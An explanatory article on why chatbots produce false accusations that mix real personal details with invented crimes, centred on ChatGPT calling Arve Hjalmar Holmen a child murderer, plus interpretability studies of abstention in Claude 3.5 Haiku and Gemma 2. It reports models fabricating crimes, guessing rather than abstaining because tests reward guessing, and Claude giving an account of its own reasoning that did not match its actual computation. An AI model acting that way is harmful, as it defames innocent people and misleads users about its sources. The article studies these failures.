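# Why language models mix true personal details with invented crimes

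## How a language model comes to say something about a person

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. When people ask chatbots about themselves or others, the answer occasionally contains a crime that never happened. Chatbots have described innocent people as murderers, sex offenders and embezzlers, often in answers that also get the person's home town, family or job right. *AI hallucinations* (2025), a statement by the Austrian privacy group noyb, describes how ChatGPT gave the Norwegian Arve Hjalmar Holmen's real home town in a story about murders that nobody had committed.

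The usual word for such an invention is "hallucination", but the US government's standards agency, NIST, prefers "confabulation". Its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) applies the term to "confidently stated but erroneous or false content", and notes an objection from some commenters that "hallucination" attributes a human trait to software. Confabulation is also the name of a human memory disorder, so the new word doesn't fully answer that objection. NIST's definition includes answers that contradict the user's prompt or the model's own earlier statements. For false accusations, it is enough to use the term more narrowly, to mean a fluent false statement that a model presents as fact.

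Take a short biography of a made-up person:

> Odile Marrowby is a vet from Pellinsea with two daughters. In 2016 a court convicted her of stealing £40,000 from an animal charity, and she spent three years in prison.

Suppose that Marrowby existed, that the first sentence were right, and that she had never stood trial. The second sentence would then be a confabulation, and the whole answer would be a partial-truth error, meaning an answer that joins correct details about a real person to a false claim about that person. To find the errors, a checker can split the answer into atomic claims, the smallest statements that are true or false by themselves. This answer has about eight: her job, her town and her daughters, which are true, and the conviction for theft, its year, the sum, the victim and the prison term, which are false. The last four depend on the conviction, so one error early in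 a sentence can lead to several false claims.

### Predicting the next word

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. No step in this loop requires checking whether the text is true. After the words "a court convicted her of", the probable next tokens are names of offences, whoever "her" refers to.

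The probabilities come from training. Developers run the model over an enormous collection of documents and adjust its weights, the numbers inside it, so that it gives more probability to the token that actually came next. At this stage the model is a base model, which only continues text. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) lists books, news articles, computer code and forum conversations among the documents a base model learns to continue. A base model given the opening line of a crime report will most likely write the rest of the report.

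The training documents aren't labeled true or false. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains why this causes many more errors about some facts than others. Spelling follows regular patterns, so a large enough model stops making spelling mistakes. But no number of pet photographs would teach a program to predict a pet's birthday, because birthdays follow no pattern, and the same is true of most facts about a private person.

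Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) estimate how often this happens in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the technical paper behind OpenAI's explanation. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, they expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. They use the share of facts that appear only once to estimate how many never appear. Their result holds even if every training document is accurate, so a model can produce a false statement without having seen a false source.

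A chatbot is a base model with further training. As Marks and colleagues describe it, the developer formats the conversation as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", and the model continues the Assistant's turn. In post-training, the developer adjusts the model's weights to make helpful and accurate turns more probable. When someone asks who Odile Marrowby is, the chatbot still produces its answer by continuing a document, in this case the conversation containing the question.

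Post-training could in principle teach the assistant to abstain when it lacks the information to answer. In Claude, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), an internal signal for familiar names affects whether this happens. Kalai and colleagues argue that the incentives favor guessing instead. Most tests that developers use to compare models award a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but not lower it. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini abstained on 1% of questions and got 75% wrong. The later gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% and got only 26% wrong, with nearly the same share of correct answers (22%, compared with 24% for o4-mini).

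Software then picks the token. Chatbots usually sample from the probabilities instead of always taking the most probable token, so a token with a probability of 0.3 comes up about three times in ten. The same question can therefore get different answers. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to reply only if it knew, and in three attempts got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in autumn. They also asked three chatbots about Kalai's doctoral dissertation and got three different titles, years and universities. All the titles and years were wrong.

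A screenshot of a false accusation records only one of the answers the model could have given. Another user may type the same question and see a different crime, or none. If an accusation appears in 2% of answers, someone who asks fifty times has about a 36% chance of never seeing it. Failing to reproduce an answer is therefore rather weak evidence that it never appeared.

### Recall and retrieval

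Recall means producing a fact that the model stored in its weights during training. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) describes these stored facts as statistical associations between a person, a property and a value, spread across the model's parameters (another word for the weights), with no direct link back to any training document. A search engine, by contrast, keeps an index that points to web pages, and its operator can delete an entry. Staufer tested 15 models on 200 people and found that the models had stored more about people with a larger presence on the web, and that larger models had stored more than smaller ones.

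A model may store a fact and still fail to recall it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested storage and recall separately for 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test storage, they gave a model the original passage up to the point where the fact appears and had it supply the fact, either by completing the text or by answering a question. To test recall, they asked about the fact without the passage, in different phrasings and in both directions (which band first played at this club, and at which club did this band first play). GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without intermediate reasoning they could not recall 25–33% of them. The best models stored obscure facts almost as often as popular ones but recalled them less often, frequently by more than 25 percentage points. When allowed to reason before answering, the models recalled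 40–65% of the stored facts that they had failed to recall directly.

Facts on Wikipedia are much better documented than the life of a small-town vet, so those storage figures surely don't apply to private people. But recall is probably uneven for them too, so a model might give Marrowby's profession when the question is worded one way and miss it when it's worded another.

The other source is retrieval, in which the system fetches web pages or documents and places their text in the model's input before the model answers. According to noyb, some time after the answer about Holmen, ChatGPT began to search the web when users ask who someone is, and it stopped producing the murder story. Retrieval gives the model better text to continue from, but the model still composes the answer token by token. Kalai and colleagues state that their analysis of errors also applies to systems with search.

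### How a true detail gets in

When a language model states a correct detail about a real person, it has recalled the detail from training, taken it from the user's own words or a retrieved page, or guessed correctly.

Besides the recall and retrieval described above, a model can get details about a person from the user's own words, which are easy to overlook as a source. Someone who asks about "Odile Marrowby, the vet from Pellinsea" will get the job and the town back in a confident sentence, and may take them as evidence that the chatbot has information on her. The details may also have come up much earlier in a long conversation.

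Lucky guesses are more common than they sound, because many personal details are easier to guess than a birthday. A guessed birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, but many people have two children, and a name is often a good clue to a person's country and language. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) describe a model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden". The model may have stored the fact, or it may have guessed because the name looks Swedish. They re-examined 1,209 statements that earlier researchers had treated as facts stored by the model GPT-2 XL. For 510 of them, the model probably relied on surface cues like this to give the correct answer, and 365 concerned subjects so obscure that the model was unlikely to have memorised anything about them.

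GPT-2 XL is an old, small model. In *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, Staufer and Morehouse (2026) tested what a more recent one, GPT-4o, produces about 303 ordinary residents of the European Union. It was right at least 60% of the time for 11 of 50 features, including gender, hair colour and languages spoken. Some of that accuracy may come from the method, since the prompts included the first two letters of the true answer mixed in with random pairs of letters. Most of these people can't have left much of a trace in the training text, but a name and a continent partly predict traits such as hair colour. In a separate test on famous people, Staufer and Morehouse found that models could converge strongly on a wrong answer. Many kept returning "ambidextrous" when the question was which hand someone writes with.

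How plausible a lucky guess is therefore depends on the detail. A model that guesses the largest city in the country a person's name suggests has a good chance of being right. It would be unlikely to arrive at Pellinsea by guessing, so an answer that named it unprompted would suggest recall or retrieval.

### How a false crime gets in

The false part of the answer has its own four routes.

- A filled-in news template. Crime reports tend to run in a standard order: the event, the victims, the place, the charge, the sentence, the public's reaction. A model trained on thousands of them can complete the sequence around any name.
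- A real crime with the wrong role. The person's name does occur in text about a crime, but as the reporter, the witness, the lawyer or the one who alerted the police. The answer turns that person into the offender.
- Another person's crime. Somebody with the same name, or a similar one, committed it.
- An accusation in the question. A user asks what Marrowby went to prison for, and a continuation that fits the question supplies an offence.

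A bare name does not normally call up a crime. When Staufer and Morehouse had models fill in a person's number of victims, the answer was "0" in roughly 80% of cases, which they put down to the models falling back on what is true of most people. (They asked for one attribute at a time, so this says less about an open question such as "who is Odile Marrowby?", where the model also has to settle what kind of story it is writing.)

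The two lists can be used to compare cases by checking, for each answer, which routes the evidence supports and which it excludes. An answer may combine several routes. For example, Marrowby's town could come from the user's question, and her daughters could be a guess. The theft could come from a local newspaper article in the training data about a real theft that she reported to the police. The model could have added the three years in prison because reports of thefts from charities tend to end with a prison sentence.

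### Why the text does not show the route

The town name "Pellinsea" is the same string of tokens whether it came from the model's weights, the question, a web page or chance, and the sentence around it is equally fluent in each case. A reader therefore can't tell from the text alone whether the model recalled the town or guessed it.

Some routes leave a trace outside the answer. Someone who has kept the whole conversation and the search results can find a detail that the user typed, a page that the system fetched or an accusation in the question. Recall and guessing leave no such trace. If the answers vary when the question is repeated, as with the three birthdays, that suggests guesswork, but steady answers don't establish recall. Saynova and colleagues gave models made-up names, so there was nothing to recall, and still collected thousands of predictions that stayed the same across rephrasings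 of the question.

Asking a chatbot where it got a detail doesn't reliably reveal the source either. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. But their measurements of the model's internal activity showed that one path estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. Claude had generated a plausible explanation that didn't match its calculation, and a chatbot's statement that it "found" a conviction in a newspaper is no more reliable.

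Researchers with access to a model's internals can better distinguish recall from guesswork, up to a point. Saynova and colleagues trained a small classifier on measurements of which internal states mattered for a prediction. It sorted predictions into exact recall, surface cues, guesswork and ordinary text continuation, and was right 72–78% of the time, where chance would give 25%. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) studied wrong answers from Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, dividing them by how strongly each depended on what the model had stored about the subject. A birthplace for the little-known "Brenda Johnston" is mostly a guess. The wrong answer "Barack Obama was born in Chicago" draws on a real and strong association between Obama and that city, and the model's internal states look much like those of correct recall. On Llama, existing detection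 methods scored 0.86–0.93 at separating the guesses from true answers, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but only 0.48–0.69 for errors like the Obama one.

When a model links a person to a real crime but gets their role wrong, the error looks like the Obama type, since the name and the crime do belong together in the training text. If so, it would be among the hardest errors to detect by examining the model's internals. This is an inference from simple one-fact questions to whole biographies. Nobody has been able to test it on the best-known false accusations, because the models that produced them were never open to this kind of examination. Investigators have had to work from the question, the answer and the public record about the person.

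## Arve Hjalmar Holmen: a father described as a murderer

In August 2024 a Norwegian man named Arve Hjalmar Holmen asked ChatGPT, "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" ChatGPT replied that he had murdered two of his sons and tried to murder the third. Nobody had ever accused Holmen of a crime. He had never held public office, and strangers had no particular reason to know his name.

The fullest public record of the case is noyb's *Complaint* (2025), which the group sent to Norway's data protection authority, Datatilsynet, on 20 March 2025. It reproduces all six sentences of ChatGPT's answer, but in the public copy noyb blacked out the date of the question, the place where Holmen lives and the age difference between his sons. The month of the question comes from the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*.

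### The answer, claim by claim

The six sentences split into about thirteen atomic claims.

| Claim in ChatGPT's answer | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Holmen is Norwegian | True | He is a Norwegian citizen |
| A tragedy brought him public attention | False | The public did not know him |
| He has three sons | True | The answer mentions two dead boys and "his third son" |
| Two of the boys were 7 and 10 | Unknown | noyb has not published their ages |
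| The family's home was in Trondheim | True of his home town | He has reportedly lived in Belgium since 2002 |
| Two of the boys died in a pond | False | Invented |
| They died in December 2020 | False | Invented |
| A court convicted him of murdering them | False | He has no convictions |
| The court also convicted him of trying to murder the third | False | He has no convictions |
| He received a sentence of 21 years | False | He has no convictions |
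| 21 years is the maximum penalty in Norway | Roughly true | It is the longest ordinary prison term for murder, but courts can extend preventive detention beyond it |
| The case shocked Trondheim and the nation, and the media covered it widely | False | There was no case |
| The case drew attention to mental health and family dynamics | False | There was no case |

Any report that ChatGPT got the boys' ages right goes beyond the evidence. noyb compares only the age difference between Holmen's sons, which it calls "eerily similar" to the three years between the two boys in ChatGPT's story. According to the BBC, Holmen made the weaker claim that the gap was roughly right. The real figure is blacked out, so nobody outside the case can check how close it was.

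ChatGPT placed the pond near the family's home in Trondheim. Trondheim is Holmen's home town, but he has lived in Belgium since 2002, according to Newser's *'Hallucinating' ChatGPT Tells Man He Killed His Kids* (2025), which cites the Norwegian newspaper Aftenposten. If so, the family probably didn't live in Trondheim in December 2020, and a strict checker would mark the claim about their home false.

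The six sentences include Holmen's home city and his number of sons only as parts of the crime story. Trondheim is the scene of the deaths, and the third son appears only as a surviving victim, whom a reader has to add to the two dead boys to get the correct number. Any story about a father who murders his children needs a place and some victims, so a model that had started to write one would have had to produce some city and some number of children, whether or not it had any information about Holmen.

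Mixing true details with an invented crime makes the answer more damaging. Someone in Trondheim who knew the family could confirm the city and the three boys, and might therefore believe the rest. Holmen told the BBC he was most scared that someone could read the answer and believe it.

### Recall from training

noyb searched newspaper archives and found no murder case connected with Holmen's name, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen leave some questions*. This makes it unlikely that the model confused him with a murderer of the same name, or that he had appeared in reports of a real murder as a witness or a neighbour. The model may still have borrowed from a case involving someone with a similar name, or from a real crime with no connection to the name at all. Otherwise the likeliest explanation for the murders is that the model filled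 in a news template.

The archive search is less relevant to the true details, because noyb was looking for a murder. If the model reproduced Holmen's hometown of Trondheim and his three sons from its training data, those facts could have come from a family-history website or a public social media page rather than a news story. Many people who have never been in the news have similar details about them online.

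Even so, the evidence for recall is rather weak. Staufer found that models store less about obscure people, and Calderon and colleagues found that models recall obscure facts less often. Newser reports that ChatGPT and other AI models had described Holmen as a politician or a company CEO in response to earlier queries. A model with a firm stored record of him would presumably have used it in those answers too.

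This isn't decisive, because some of the wrong answers came from other models, which may have trained on different text. A weak association between the name and Trondheim could also affect one answer and not the next. But nobody has publicly identified a page from before August 2024 that connects Holmen with his three sons, so recall is only a possible explanation for that detail.

### Details from the conversation

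Holmen may have supplied the true details himself. noyb told The Decoder that he had asked ChatGPT about his brother earlier in the same chat and had discussed other things there. noyb published a screenshot of the answer that called him a murderer, but not the rest of the chat.

A chatbot's input normally includes the earlier part of the chat. If Holmen had written that his brother grew up in Trondheim, the city would have been in the input when he asked about himself. The chatbot's own replies are also part of the input, so Trondheim could have been there even if he never typed it. If ChatGPT had guessed in an earlier answer that the brother came from Trondheim, that guess would have made the city more probable in the answer about Holmen, especially if the brothers share a surname.

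The crime could have carried over in the same way. noyb told the BBC that Holmen made a number of searches that day, including one for his brother's name, and got "multiple different stories that were all incorrect". If one of those stories involved a death or a trial, a second grim story would have been a more natural continuation of the chat. noyb has not described the other stories in enough detail to check this.

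noyb did say that ChatGPT's memory feature was off. Memory carries information from a user's past chats into new ones, so turning it off would exclude details that Holmen had given on some other occasion. It has no effect on what he typed earlier in the same chat. noyb itself acknowledged to the BBC that the previous searches could have influenced the answer about the children. It added that language models are a "black box" and that OpenAI does not reply to requests for access to personal data.

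The regulators may be able to find out where the correct details came from. A footnote in noyb's complaint gives a permanent link to the conversation, though noyb blacked out the link in the public copy. If it opens the whole chat, the regulators can read what Holmen typed before the question. A message mentioning his three sons would explain the correct number without any recall. If neither the sons nor Trondheim came up earlier, recall and guesswork would be the only remaining explanations.

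### A lucky guess

Trondheim is one of Norway's largest cities, and having three children is common. A rough calculation shows how often a guess would be right about both.

Suppose that the model chose its details by picking a Norwegian father at random. About 4% of Norway's population lives in Trondheim, on Statistics Norway's figures. Assume also that 20% of fathers have three children, and that each child is equally likely to be a boy or a girl, so that one in eight families with three children has only boys. The chance that the random father matches Holmen on both details is then

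0.04 × 0.20 × 0.125 = 0.001,

or 1 in 1,000. Norway has more than a million fathers, so on these assumptions the description "from Trondheim, with three sons" fits over a thousand of them.

The age gap adds little to this, because three years is an ordinary gap between siblings. Three brothers also form three pairs, and a matching age gap in any pair could have seemed eerie.

The calculation is weak because a language model doesn't generate details at the rates found in the population. A city's share of the text about Norwegian crimes can be far from its share of Norway's residents. The details also depend on each other. After writing about two murdered boys, a model has a better than even chance of making the surviving child a boy, because the story is already about sons. And a story in which a father kills at least one child and fails to kill another needs at least two children, so three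 is a more probable number in that story than among fathers in general.

These effects can change the result a lot. Suppose, with made-up but reasonable numbers, that the model sets 15% of its Norwegian murder stories in Trondheim, gives the father three children in a quarter of them, and makes all three boys in a quarter of those. The chance of a match is then 0.15 × 0.25 × 0.25, or about 1 in 100.

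It could also be much lower than 1 in 1,000. Staufer and Morehouse found that models can give the same wrong answer repeatedly, and a model that set nearly all its invented Norwegian murders in Oslo would almost never guess Trondheim.

An experiment could replace these assumptions with a measurement. Someone with access to the August 2024 model could invent several thousand Norwegian names, ask who each person is, and count how often the answer mentions both Trondheim and three sons. The model can't recall anything about people who don't exist, so this count would give the rate for guesswork. The experimenter could then ask about Holmen many times, each time in a new chat, and compare the two rates. If Trondheim and three sons appeared in 5% of the answers about Holmen and in 0.1% of the answers about invented people, that would be good evidence of recall.

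### Why striking matches reach the news

The figure of 1 in 1,000 estimates how often a guess would match, not the probability that ChatGPT guessed. To interpret it correctly, readers need to know roughly how many answers were possible.

If 10,000 people each asked a chatbot about themselves and got an invented crime, and each story had a 1 in 1,000 chance of including the right home town and set of children by luck, about ten people would get a match. At 1 in 100, about a hundred would. Most of the others would get a story that obviously described somebody else, so they would have less reason to call a lawyer or a newspaper. Journalists would hear mainly from the people whose stories matched, and to each of those people the match would look too precise to be an accident.

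Selection of this kind is probably at work in Holmen's case at three stages. He asked several questions, and the answers that made him a politician or a CEO did not become news. Newser reports that the murder claim was the one that worried him. noyb then chose his case from whatever others it had heard about. In noyb's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), the criteria for taking on a project include a high chance of success and an assessment of the facts and the complainant. In its statement on the case, noyb also argues that the mix of identifiable personal data and false information leaves no doubt that OpenAI broke the law. An answer that got everything about Holmen wrong would have made a weaker complaint. Finally, editors chose to cover a story about a father and his murdered children, which is more newsworthy than a wrong date of birth. (noyb's first complaint about ChatGPT's accuracy, in April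 2024, concerned exactly that.)

People also decide which details count as a match after reading an answer. Holmen's answer happened to match his home town and his sons. A different answer might have matched his job, his age, his wife's name or the street where he grew up, and it would have seemed just as uncanny. Suppose an invented biography contains eight personal details, each with an independent 10% chance of being right by guesswork. The chance that at least two are right is about 19%, compared with 1% for two particular details named in advance.

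This doesn't show that chance is the best explanation, because striking matches are more likely to reach the news whatever produced them. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 people had mentioned their home town and children earlier in the same chat, and the model reused both details every time. Those 200 matches would outnumber the lucky guesses at either of the two rates. So even if people rarely supply the details themselves, the conversation could account for most of the matches that reach the news. The same would be true of recall if models had stored these details about a few per cent of private people.

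The conversation seems the more likely source of the true details about Holmen, because he had been asking about his family in the same chat and this explanation relies least on coincidence. The unpublished part of the chat could prove this wrong.

### Attempts to get the answer again

noyb told The Decoder that the same story had appeared in a different person's account and could be reconstructed in others, but it has not shared evidence for this. If the claim is true, Holmen's earlier messages are a much weaker explanation for the story, because another user's chat would not contain them.

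A tester who typed only Holmen's name in a new chat and got a story about two dead boys and a third son in Trondheim would have strong evidence that something in the model connected him with those details. If a tester asked fifty times and got a murder in Oslo once, that would suggest only that the model sometimes invents crimes for Norwegian names. A tester who mentioned the sons or the murders in the question would learn almost nothing from the answer.

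The Decoder tried to reproduce the answer with ChatGPT, Mistral, Gemini, DeepSeek and Claude, and failed with all five. This is weak evidence against noyb's claim. The last four come from other companies, and nobody had suggested that they would produce the same story about Holmen. ChatGPT had changed since August 2024. OpenAI told the BBC that the complaint concerned an earlier version, which it had since improved by adding online search. Neither OpenAI's statement nor noyb's complaint names the model that produced the answer, so an outsider wouldn't know which version to test even if OpenAI still offered it.

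The effect of web search on Holmen's case is less certain than some of the coverage suggests. In its public statement, noyb wrote that ChatGPT had stopped calling him a murderer, but in its complaint, dated the same day, it wrote only that web search "might mean that it is less likely" for the answer to appear again. The complaint's wording fits the evidence better, because a few answers without the accusation are weak evidence that it won't return. When a search finds no pages about Holmen, the model still relies on recall and guesswork unless it abstains.

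Newer models are also hard to use for testing because of the publicity. Since March 2025, news sites have published Holmen's name next to the words "murder", "sons" and "Trondheim". A model trained on those articles could associate him with a murder even though every article says that he is innocent. Testers would learn little about what happened in 2024 from such a model, because it might be garbling the news coverage if it accused him again, or recalling it if it answered correctly.

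Simone Stumpf, a professor of responsible and interactive AI at the University of Glasgow, told the BBC that even people who work on these models often don't know why a model produced a particular piece of information. To investigate this case, outsiders would need at least the whole chat and the version of the model, and they have neither.

### The complaint and its progress

Holmen first complained to OpenAI directly and received what noyb calls a "template-answer". When the story became public, OpenAI said it was still reviewing his case and was researching ways to make its models more accurate. It also pointed to its Privacy Center, where users can ask for corrections or deletions, as The Decoder reports.

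The complaint relies on Article 5(1)(d) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, which Norway also applies. The article requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase errors. OpenAI warns users that ChatGPT can make mistakes, but noyb argues that a disclaimer doesn't remove this duty. Noyb asked Datatilsynet to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and to fine-tune the model, or train it further, to produce accurate results about Holmen. It also asked for a temporary restriction on the use of his data during the investigation and suggested a fine.

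Whether deletion would work depends on how the false murder claim got into the answer. noyb worries that the incorrect data may still be inside the model, partly because ChatGPT uses people's chats for further training by default. That could be right if later training included the false answer. But if the model made up the story while answering, its weights may not have contained the claim beforehand, and there may be nothing specific to erase. The model could also still invent a different crime for him later.

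Fine-tuning might teach the model to abstain when someone asks about Holmen, but it wouldn't necessarily help the next private person whose name a model attaches to a crime. Blocking has a similar limit. According to noyb, OpenAI argued in the earlier case about a date of birth that it could not correct the information and could only block it in response to certain prompts.

noyb had hoped to keep the case in Norway. Under the GDPR, a complaint against a company with a European base usually goes to the regulator in the country of that base, and OpenAI opened an office in Dublin in September 2023. noyb argued that the Dublin office was mainly a sales operation with no real power over ChatGPT, and it directed the complaint at the American company alone. The argument didn't keep the case with Datatilsynet, and Ireland's Data Protection Commission is now the lead authority. The complaint about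 the date of birth went the same way, as noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* records: Austria's regulator concluded in September 2024 that the case wasn't its responsibility alone, and by January 2025 the Irish commission was handling it.

European regulators have had little success against OpenAI on this issue. Italy's data protection authority fined the company €15 million in November 2024 for several GDPR violations, but the Court of Rome annulled the decision on 18 March 2026, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe*.

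There is no ruling in Holmen's case. noyb's case page still listed the complaint as pending in about November 2026, 20 months after it was filed. The last entry in the page's log is an update from the Irish commission on 30 June 2025.

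## Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma 2: when a familiar name switches off "I don't know"

When Arve Hjalmar Holmen asked ChatGPT who he was, it could have answered that it had no information about him. Outsiders can't examine why it didn't, but researchers have looked inside several other models to see why they answer or abstain. Much of this work concerns entity recognition, an internal signal that the model has learned facts about a name. In some models, a familiar name seems to switch off abstention even when the model can't recall the fact the user wants.

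### How a model recalls a fact

A language model is a stack of layers. Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, has 26. For each token, the model keeps a list of numbers (2,304 in Gemma 2 2B), and each layer adds to those numbers. Components called attention heads copy information from one token's list to another's. After the last layer, the model uses the list for the prompt's last token to compute the probabilities for the next token.

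Suppose the prompt is "Kawhi Leonard plays for the". The model recalls the team in roughly three steps:

1. Early layers assemble the name. "Leonard" alone could be anybody, so attention heads copy information about "Kawhi" to the last token of the name. The list at that token then comes to include things associated with the whole name, such as basketball and the NBA.
2. In later layers, other attention heads extract an attribute from the name and copy it to the end of the prompt, where the model will produce its answer.
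3. The last layers turn the attribute into a high probability for a particular next token, such as "Clippers".

Mor Geva and others described these steps in 2023, and Cheang and colleagues relied on them in their study of errors like the one about Barack Obama's birthplace. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues found a similar circuit in Gemma 2. They ran the model on a prompt with an unfamiliar name, replaced part of its internal state with that from a prompt with a familiar name, and measured how far the prediction moved toward the answer for the familiar name. They also listed the words that individual attention heads promoted. For "Kawhi Leonard", one head promoted "NBA" and "basketball", while another promoted "Clippers" and "Raptors", two of his teams, but also "Niagara".

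Nothing in these steps produces "I don't know". If the heads retrieve no team from the name "Odile Marrowby", team names are still likely continuations of "plays for the". The model abstains only if something else makes an apology more probable than a team name.

### Features and sparse autoencoders

The individual numbers in a model's lists are hard to interpret, because each one takes part in many unrelated patterns. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns across the whole list that correspond to something a person can describe, such as basketball or an unfamiliar name. To find them, they can train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each list as a sum of a few features from a very large dictionary:

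x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Here x is the list of numbers, b is a constant, each d is the pattern for one feature, and each a is how active that feature is. For any token, nearly all the a's are zero. Researchers label each feature after reading the passages on which it is most active, so the label "unfamiliar name" is their interpretation.

They can test a label by steering, which means adding a multiple of d to the list while the model runs. If adding the "unfamiliar name" pattern makes the model abstain about a famous person, the feature can affect abstention. This doesn't establish that the feature causes abstention when nobody is steering the model.

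### Four names in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how it handled questions about four people. They used a 30-million-feature relative of the sparse autoencoder to map how features activate or suppress each other on a single prompt.

The first name tested was Michael Batkin, about whom Haiku had no facts. Without the chat format, Haiku completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". Given the question in the chat format, it produced an apology and a statement that it could find no definitive record of a sports figure with that name.

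In the chat format, a group of "can't answer" features became active. These features are also active when the Assistant corrects a user's premise or says it lacks information. Features that respond to the chat format itself activated them, which suggests they are on by default for any question. Features for unfamiliar names activated them further. Sports features pushed toward naming a sport, but not strongly enough to override the "can't answer" features.

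With Michael Jordan, by contrast, features related to Jordan activated "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppressed the "can't answer" group, and Haiku answered "Basketball". On this account, the "can't answer" group stayed on by default for Batkin because nothing suppressed it, so Haiku didn't have to detect that it knew nothing about him.

The researchers then asked Haiku to name a paper by Josh Batson, who co-wrote the study, and one by Andrej Karpathy, a much better-known AI researcher.

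| Question | "Known" features | Haiku's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which sport does Michael Batkin play? | Did not suppress the default | Abstained |
| Which sport does Michael Jordan play? | Active | "Basketball" |
| Name a paper by Josh Batson | Inactive | Abstained |
| Name a paper by Andrej Karpathy | Weakly active | Named a famous paper that Karpathy did not write |

Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks". This was a sensible guess, since Karpathy is known for work on deep learning and the paper is one of the best known in the field, but Haiku shouldn't have answered at all. Karpathy's name seems to have activated the "known" features enough to suppress the default "I don't know", although the model had no reliable record of what he had written. Those features respond to a familiar person, whether or not the model knows the particular fact in question.

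Lindsey and colleagues tested the account by changing the features directly. Increasing the "known" features on the Batkin question made Haiku name a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. Increasing them on the Batson question made it invent a paper, and a larger increase had a stronger effect. Reducing them on the Jordan question sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical" instead of "Basketball". A large enough reduction on the Karpathy question made Haiku abstain.

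Increasing the "unfamiliar name" features on the Jordan question did not make Haiku abstain. The interventions that did work had to be large compared with the features' normal activity, and Lindsey and colleagues concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism. Their method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. The four cases are therefore good evidence that this mechanism can operate in Haiku, but they don't show how often it does.

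### Known and unknown names in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1

Ferrando and colleagues used a much larger set of about 34,700 basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata. They asked Gemma 2 for several attributes of each, such as a player's birthplace, birth date and teams. They classed an entity as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they discarded the rest.

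They then gave every feature a separation score, equal to the share of known names on which it was active minus the share of unknown names on which it was active. A feature active on 80% of known names and 10% of unknown ones would score 0.7. They ranked the features by their lowest score across the four types of entity and kept the top ones, so a feature that responded only to basketball players would not qualify. The best features were in the middle layers. The top "known" feature responded to "Michael Jordan" and the film "12 Angry Men", and the top "unknown" feature responded to "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

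These features separate the two groups fairly well but not cleanly. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) reports scores of 0.874 for Gemma 2 2B's "known" feature and 0.745 for its "unknown" feature on 800 entities held back for testing, where 0.5 is chance. Ferrando and colleagues also tried 283 songs that came out after the models' training data ended. The "known" feature was active on 6% of the titles in Gemma 2 2B and 22% in the larger Gemma 2 9B. In a misfire, a name would seem familiar even though the model couldn't have any facts about what it refers to. These results fit that pattern, though some titles may have matched older text.

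For the steering test, the researchers asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown entities. The unmodified model abstained on some of them, and it abstained on almost all of them when the researchers increased the "unknown" feature. When they altered the model's weights so that no component could write this feature's pattern, abstention fell sharply. Increasing the "known" feature reduced abstention only slightly overall, but it made the model invent facts about a non-existent player called Wilson Brown when it would otherwise have abstained.

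The base model already had these features before anyone trained it to abstain, so it already separated familiar from unfamiliar names. Chat training probably made use of that distinction.

The "unknown" feature also affected recall. The attention heads that extract attributes normally attend more to a familiar name than to an unfamiliar one. Increasing the "unknown" feature made them attend less to the name, even when the model had facts about it. The feature may therefore make recall harder as well as making abstention more likely.

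Steering had less effect in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and in Llama the "known" feature did not reduce abstention at all. Strong steering with the "unknown" feature can also produce a wrong answer instead of an abstention. Without steering, Gemma 2 2B answered that the basketball player Leo Barnhorst was born in Berlin. A moderate push on the "unknown" feature made it abstain, but a stronger push, still within the main experiment's range, made it describe him as "a professional soccer player".

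### People the model half knows

The entities that Ferrando and colleagues discarded are the ones most relevant to false accusations. They asked the model about three attributes of each player. If it got the birthplace right but the birth date and teams wrong, they classed the player as neither known nor unknown and excluded him from the experiment. Partial-truth errors have a similar mix of right and wrong details. Excluding these players made sense for finding clear signals, but it means that the steering results come only from names classed as known or unknown.

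At least in Gemma 2 2B, familiarity is a matter of degree. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) found that a single attention head in the model separated common real entities from obscure real ones with a score of 0.993.

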